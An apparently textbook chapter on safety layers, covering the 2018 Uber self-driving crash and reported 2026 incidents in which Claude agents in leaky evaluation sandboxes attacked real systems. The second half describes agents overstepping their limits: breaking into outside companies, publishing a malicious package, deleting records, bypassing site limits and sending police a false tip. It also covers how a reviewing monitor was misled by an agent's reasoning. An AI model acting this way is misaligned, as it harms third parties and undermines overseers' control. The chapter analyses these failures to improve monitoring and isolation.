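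## A delayed and disabled emergency brake: the 2018 Uber crash

Designers may be tempted to weaken a safety layer that stops a car too often. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's software had an emergency braking function, but Uber had delayed it to avoid false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems might conflict. This left the car dependent on the operator in the driver's seat, whose phone was streaming a television show.

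The fullest account of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's recordings.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
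| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
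| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

The car lost a little speed before the alarm because it was slowing for a right turn on its planned route, not because it had responded to Herzberg. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

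The car reported no sensor failure, and its radar detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away, so condition 2 seems to have held. The software also did what its designers intended, so checking the code against the design (condition 3) would not have revealed the problem. The design was wrong about pedestrians, which falls under condition 1. The software assigned likely goals by object type. It usually expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane and unknown objects to stay where they were, but it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a pedestrian would cross only from a series of past positions, which it discarded whenever it changed an object's classification. Because it reclassified Herzberg repeatedly, it kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways.

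Uber knew that people cross roads this way. Its operators told investigators that they regularly met jaywalkers, and their training included them.

A correct prediction even 2.5 seconds before impact would have been early enough. The car was then about 48 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding Uber's limits on automatic braking.

The emergency function relied on the same predictions as the rest of the driving software, so one error affected both the controller and the monitor that should have caught it. This violates condition 7. A separate monitor would only have needed to detect that something solid was moving into the car's lane, without classifying Herzberg.

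### Nineteen metres without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this delay, but the software gave no alarm when the delay began.

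If the danger remained afterwards, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

During the suppression, the car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph, or from 19.3 to 18.1 m/s. If its speed fell evenly, it travelled

(19.3 + 18.1)/2 × 1 s = 18.7 m.

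It had only about 22.3 metres left when the second began. The stopping-distance formula from the car-and-wall example then gives the steady braking needed at each point:

| | Distance left | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression begins | 22.3 m | 8.4 m/s² |
| Suppression ends | 3.6 m | 46 m/s² |

Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. At the start of the one-second delay, the car could just have stopped in time if full braking had begun within a tenth of a second. By the end of the delay, stopping in time would have required five times the braking that the road allowed.

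Together, the two rules also prevented hard braking in the emergencies that most needed it. The software suppressed braking when its limits were too low to prevent the collision, then braked a second later only if the same limits were high enough. If an obstacle stays in the way, the required braking rises during the wait, so the software could pass the second test only if the obstacle moved away or the first estimate had been too pessimistic.

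Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented this crash. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph instead of 39, because the software restricted how quickly braking force could increase. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. Of the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact, 4.4 passed before the software recognised the danger, and suppression took up another second, leaving 0.2. Response-time analysis can bound how long tasks take to run, but the layer would have failed condition 5 even if every program had met its deadline.

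### Why a car should not brake at every alarm

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber introduced the delay because it feared that its unfinished software would detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres to avoid them. A car that brakes hard unnecessarily may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Rear-end collisions were therefore a real danger, but these figures do not show how many followed needless braking.

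Waiting helps if false detections tend to disappear quickly. Suppose that the software checks ten times a second and that a false detection has an even chance of vanishing at each check. (Both numbers are invented.) At 43.2 mph, the trade-off is:

| Wait | False alarms that remain | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 m |
| 0.2 s | 25% | 3.9 m |
| 0.5 s | 3% | 9.7 m |
| 1 s | 0.1% | 19.3 m |

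The car travels as far during the second half-second of delay as during the first, but the extra wait removes only 3 per cent of the original false alarms. Real errors may last longer, since a radar reflection from a metal sign doesn't vanish at random, and waiting would then remove fewer of them. A designer has to measure how long false detections last before choosing the delay, and has to start the whole process earlier to allow for it.

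The response can also depend on how certain the software is. A needless warning or slight reduction in speed does little harm, so the software can warn or slow down early and brake hard only when it has better evidence. But Uber's software held the car's speed while the classification kept changing, a sign of uncertainty, and sounded no alert to the operator until the suppression had ended.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development. It objected that Uber combined this delay with a policy of not braking only to make a crash less severe, and did not have enough other protection.

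### Volvo's emergency brake

The Volvo XC90 came with a system that warned the driver of a likely collision and braked if the driver did not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists, and it worked whenever a person drove the car, but starting Uber's software automatically switched it off. Although both companies had agreed to this arrangement, it violates condition 6 because an untrusted controller disabled an independent safety layer.

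Early reports gave a different reason for this from the one in the final investigation. Fortune (2018), citing the preliminary findings, reported that Uber switched off Volvo's braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". In the final account, the fear of false alarms explains the one-second suppression in Uber's own software. Uber and Volvo gave two other reasons for disabling the factory system:

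- Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals.
- The car's brake module had no rule for deciding which command to follow if both systems told it to brake.

These were real engineering problems. Radar interference could make either layer miss an obstacle or detect one that wasn't there. The simplest rule for the brake module would be to follow the stronger command. The car would then miss a hazard only if both layers missed it, but it would also brake for either layer's false alarms. If each layer braked needlessly once in 10,000 miles, the car would do so about twice in that distance. Hard braking by one layer could also disrupt the other's attempt to steer round an obstacle.

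Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system gave a warning 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results need some caution because Volvo tested its own product and assumed perfect sensors, a straight path and a constant walking speed. The variations were not a random sample, so 17 out of 20 does not mean an 85 per cent chance of survival. The simulations also fit poorly with the system's stated limits. Its pedestrian function worked up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the simulated braking began, and it could reduce speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. Braking from about 43.6 mph would therefore leave the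 car travelling at more than 13 mph, rather than the reported speed of under 10 mph.

Tests by Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, provide some independent support. Thatcham recreated the encounter on a closed course with the same car model and speed, and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. None of these tests included Uber's radars, so they show what the factory system could do alone, not what it would have done if Uber had left it running without fixing the interference.

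### A person as the fallback

With Volvo's system off and its own braking suppressed, Uber relied on the operator. Condition 4 requires a fallback that can bring the car to safety from every state in which it takes over. Whether a person can do this depends on attention as well as on speed and distance.

Suppose an attentive operator needs 1.5 seconds to brake after an alarm. At 20 m/s (about 45 mph) with braking of 9 m/s², the alarm must come at least

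20²/(2 × 9) + 20 × 1.5 = 52 m

before the obstacle, or 2.6 seconds ahead. Volvo's simulated warning came at almost that point. Uber's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver.

An operator who was watching the road would not have needed the alarm. Herzberg was in plain view, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and start to respond. The lower figure assumes that the driver noticed her only when the car left a curve, 74 metres from the point of impact, and had to brake within 1.9 seconds. This estimate is cautious, because a car that stops in about 22 metres could travel at full speed for 2.6 seconds after the curve and still stop in time.

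The operator looked down for about five seconds and looked up one second before impact. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. This broke company rules, but lapses of attention were foreseeable. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and people monitor automation poorly and tend to watch it less closely the more reliable it seems.

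Uber did little to make sure that its fallback, the human operator, was available. In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew from two people to one, who now also had to record unusual events on a tablet. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the operator had to keep her hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake at all times. A camera faced her, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. Uber's car had no check on its operator comparable to the one in the pendulum's safety layer, which checked every few milliseconds that the neural network was still responding.

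### Changes at Uber and the regulators' response

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed five contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, its failure to deal with their complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. It also found that the braking rules and the removal of Volvo's system had both increased the risk of testing on public roads. These two findings are more useful to a safety-layer designer than the probable cause, because a better design could have protected Herzberg from a distracted operator.

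Uber stopped road testing after the crash and resumed in December 2018. Its internal audit had recommended an independent system that brakes automatically when a collision is imminent. The company made these changes:

- Volvo's warning and braking stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency, and the two companies agreed which braking command takes priority in which circumstances.
- Uber shortened the suppression in stages and then removed it. The software now also braked hard when it could only reduce the severity of a crash.
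- The software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
- Two people rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

The conflict between the two braking systems therefore had an engineering solution, which took at most nine months.

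Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the stopping distance it needs at 45, so fewer situations call for emergency braking. The result doesn't show that the suppression had been unnecessary at the old speed. Uber also ran the newer software on the sensor data recorded in the crash. The software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. This is good evidence that the changes fix this particular failure, but weaker evidence about other failures, because Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one.

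The NTSB asked the road safety regulator NHTSA to require safety reports from companies that test automated cars and to evaluate those reports. It asked Arizona to approve such tests only after experts had reviewed a plan for preventing crashes and keeping operators attentive, and it asked Uber to complete a formal safety management system. NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory, arguing that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way forward. In April 2026, the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed NHTSA's response as unacceptable and Arizona's as awaited. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* reports that the recommendation to Uber closed in 2024 and that another developer has acquired Uber's automated driving unit.

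No federal standard required emergency braking in 2018, so switching it off broke no rule. The US has since mandated it, though NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a move to postpone the deadline. Installing emergency braking doesn't guarantee that it stays on when software takes over the driving. In 2026, the NTSB asked Ford to require that emergency braking be engaged in new vehicles with BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, and asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on the same point for all manufacturers. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that by July the government was also working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

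## Isolation of AI agents under test: the 2026 Anthropic incidents

Uber disabled Volvo's emergency brake because it conflicted with the software under test. Testers of AI agents also disable safety layers, but for a better reason. An *agent* is a language model that acts by running commands and calling other software. To measure how well a model can break into computers, testers have to remove the filters that would normally block it from trying. The remaining safeguard is the *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that serves as the agent's partition and should keep it from reaching anything outside.

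In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic discovered that some of the sandboxes it used to test its Claude models had an open connection to the internet.

### Four tests that reached real systems

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a piece of secret text. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments, and the models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases. An assessment that Anthropic published on 9 September added a fourth.

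| Model | Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort the task | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository; 15 systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database | 1 |
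| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real | 1 |

The repository's own security system removed the malicious package in less than an hour. The runs themselves lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

### A setting that nobody had checked

These tests relied on condition 6, that the untrusted component cannot bypass the safety layer. One network setting was supposed to guarantee this, so it was as much a part of the trusted base as any code. A verified kernel such as seL4 would not have helped, because it enforces its configuration even when that configuration is wrong.

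Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew about it. Presumably each thought the other had closed it. It would have been easy to check. Before each test, a program inside the sandbox can try to contact an outside address, and the test starts only if every attempt fails. This check covers only the routes the program tries, but here the route was simply open. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

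The prompt turned the mistake into something close to a common-cause failure. The statement that the model had no internet access would have been true and harmless if the network had been closed, but with the network open, it gave the model a reason to treat every real system it found as part of the exercise. One false belief about the network therefore weakened both the sandbox and the model's own restraint. None of the four prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic now recommends writing such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), which still apply when the configuration is wrong, instead of as claims about the environment.

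The Opus 4.6 test also lacked a fallback. The obvious safe action for an agent under test is to stop. This model tried to abort when it could no longer reach its target, and seven more times later in the run, but the task continued. Anthropic's new guidance tells testers to confirm beforehand that each exercise has a solution, since agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it.

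### Months before anyone noticed

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The earliest of the other three dates from April. Anthropic began looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its own models had escaped from a test environment. By the next day, Anthropic had identified all three. The evidence had been in the records all along. The two victims Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything.

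Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, which is a poor way to find rare events. The first review covered 141,006 runs, and six of them belonged to the three incidents. A random sample of 1 per cent of the runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. A 95 per cent chance would have required sampling about 39 per cent of the runs, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise what the transcript showed.

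The July review was wide, but it missed a set of transcripts that included the January run. That run came to light only when staff were assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

Runs of ten hours or more leave plenty of time to intervene, so an active monitor could easily have met condition 5. Anthropic has since added a monitor that checks for attempts to leave the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

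### Anthropic's judgement of the models

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew much of that defence, writing that it should not have used the models' statements to make such strong claims about their beliefs.

The new assessment identifies two faults, *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and *recklessness* (continuing with a task even when this could cause harm). The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that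 saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

The internal model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because the model continued the attack in most reruns from the same point.

Anthropic found no sign that the agents had tried to conceal anything, coordinated with each other or pursued a goal beyond the assigned exercise. Its newer models did better in a simulated version of the test but still performed poorly. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. These rates probably overstate the danger, because the auditing program was designed to provoke such behaviour and some models correctly concluded that they were in a simulation.

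All of this is Anthropic's assessment of its own models and tests. METR has an agreement to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. Kok Tin Gan, head of the security company NyxLab, told PBS that the issue is increasingly what authority agents have and which of their actions require approval. Putting more weight on authority and approval than on the models' reasoning is right for a safety layer, because its guarantee is supposed to hold whatever the advanced controller believes.

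### Unintended actions on real websites

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases from tests and the company's own work. Claude had run commands on a server with a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide and falsely wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area.

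Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in the earlier incidents. But these tasks were unrelated to hacking. According to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the examples described in detail came from work such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms, and in most of them the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

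*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The Korean summary adds that access stays off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. This reverses the earlier practice of running tests on the assumption that they were isolated. However, tests without live web access provide less evidence about how an agent behaves on the live web.

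### What engineers can verify about an agent's layer

A network rule is the easiest part to verify. Anthropic's guidance for cybersecurity tests allows the sandbox one outside connection, to the interface through which the model runs. Whether the rule allows a given connection has a definite answer, so engineers could prove that a filter program enforces it, using the methods that VeriPhy and CopilotVerifier apply to monitors. They would also have to show that all traffic passes through the filter, because even a perfect filter would have been useless in the 2026 incidents if the open connection had bypassed it.

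Permission checks are similar. A program can decide exactly whether an agent may delete files in a certain directory, but not whether deleting them is wise. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a database agent that has to free disk space. The agent misunderstands the name of a backup directory called "active" and deletes the company's only restore points. Every permission check passes because the agent is entitled to run the command.

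A *trace monitor* reads the record of an agent's actions and looks for forbidden patterns, as VeriMon does with event streams. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model*, proves such monitors correct with Verus, a tool for verifying programs in the language Rust. They apply to groups of agents that share data, and they detect four kinds of conflict:

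- an agent acts on a value that changed while it was composing its answer
- an agent plans to use a tool that is no longer available when it acts
- an agent builds on another agent's result that is later withdrawn
- the effects of tool calls occur in the wrong order.

In Khan's example of the first kind, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile the traveller changes the date to 21 June, but the agent still books the 14th. The booking contradicts the current record even though no component has failed. The monitor compares the value the agent read with any value written before the agent acted, and reports a conflict if they differ.

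Khan proves that the detectors are sound and complete for the formal definitions of these conflicts. The whole development, which also covers software that prevents the conflicts, has 274 proof obligations. It depends on two axioms about how data are represented and on the assumption that the computer's locks work. In a live test with three families of language model, the verified software stopped the third kind of conflict in all 120 sessions where a supervisor withdrew a plan.

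Khan makes a larger assumption about the agents, that a model is deterministic and always produces the same output from the same inputs. Some systems enforce this by recording and replaying outputs, but language models in ordinary use aren't deterministic. Without determinism, Khan claims only soundness.

These detectors would have correctly reported nothing in the four incidents, because each run involved a single agent and none of the four definitions mentions harm. A trace monitor with a different rule, that the agent may contact only listed machines, could have caught all four incidents, but the prompts show that nobody had written the list it would need.

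### When the monitor is a language model

Nobody has a formula for "harmful", so developers give that judgement to another model. Condition 3 then loses its meaning, because the code has no exact condition to implement, and the only evidence is measurement. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts from the three incidents it had studied in depth. The table shows two of these monitors. One approves or denies each action before it happens, as in the coding product Claude Code. The other, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, reviews transcripts afterwards.

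| Incident | Actions the approval monitor would have denied | Result of the later review |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Missed; about 1% of actions flagged |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught; about 50% flagged during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model remarked on the harm |

The monitor that Anthropic built after the incidents caught them reliably, but like Uber's rerun of its crash data, this is only weak evidence that it would catch other failures. The filters on Anthropic's public models would also have blocked all three incidents. But they flag the hacking exercise itself, in more than 40 per cent of the model's turns, so a test of hacking ability couldn't run with them switched on.

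The share of flagged actions was only 1 per cent for Mythos 5 because the reviewing model could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. The reviewing model accepted this error from the model it was supposed to check. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the share rose to about 50 per cent.

### The same error in different models

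Models can also arrive at the same error separately. Anthropic placed nine Claude models at the points where the original models had taken harmful steps, and recorded how often each declined to proceed. (All percentages are approximate.)

| Incident replayed | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 53–67% | 80% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | 85% | 22–27% | near 0% | 75% |

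Opus 5 always refused in the incident in the first row but almost never in the one in the second row, where Opus 4.7 and the internal model also went ahead nearly every time. The first result alone would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing Opus 5 as a monitor. At the later point where the internal model had originally recognised a real target and stopped, six of the nine models did not stop in any rerun. Mythos 5.1 stopped most often, in about 14 per cent of reruns.

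As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, how often two versions fail together depends heavily on the pair and on the input. The comparison is limited because the models were continuing another model's work, which may have made them more likely to proceed, and because proceeding with an attack isn't the same as approving one as a monitor. All nine models also come from one company, so the figures don't measure how often models from different companies share an error.

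### Requiring several models to agree

Semantic Quorum Assurance, He and Yu's scheme for agents that manage cloud computers, uses a panel of models as the monitor. An agent submits a proposed change with the evidence for it. Several validator models, from different families and with different roles such as security auditor or database administrator, vote on the proposal. They can read data but cannot change anything. A gate carries out the change only if enough validators approve and none with a veto objects, and the approval rule is stricter for riskier changes.

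Engineers can verify the gate, because whether the votes carry valid signatures and satisfy the rule is a definite question. A proof would establish that no change takes effect without the panel's approval, though not that the approval was right. That depends on how often the validators are wrong together, which He and Yu measure with a correlation coefficient ρ. If two validators each approve an unsafe change with probability p, both approve it with probability

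p² + ρp(1 − p).

He and Yu report that a single validator approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes. With p = 0.185, a second validator would help this much:

| ρ | Both approve an unsafe change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 11.0% |
| 1 | 18.5% |

The values of ρ are illustrative. As with the β-factor, adding more validators of the same kind helps little once their errors are correlated. He and Yu's design therefore treats validators from one family as highly correlated, up to ρ = 1, unless there is better evidence.

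In their tests, the full panel approved only 0.3 per cent of unsafe changes, whereas three validators with independent errors would all approve about 0.6 per cent. The vetoes and the different roles may explain part of this result. But the safety results also exclude ambiguous scenarios, where different models seem most likely to go wrong together. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, a test set without difficult inputs will make the validators look more independent than they are. The four incidents were ambiguous in this way, because the prompt described a simulation while the network contained plenty of evidence that it was not one.

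The evidence that accompanies each proposal is another shared cause of failure, because it includes the proposing agent's summary of its own reasoning, which every validator may read. Mythos 5's reasoning misled one reviewer, and the same text could mislead a whole panel at once, even if different companies built its members. He and Yu list malicious instructions hidden in the evidence as an attack on the validators, but reasoning can mislead validators without being malicious. Their design already gives validators system data that a trusted component has fetched independently. Anthropic's experiment suggests that also withholding the agent's reasoning from at least some validators could make a large difference.
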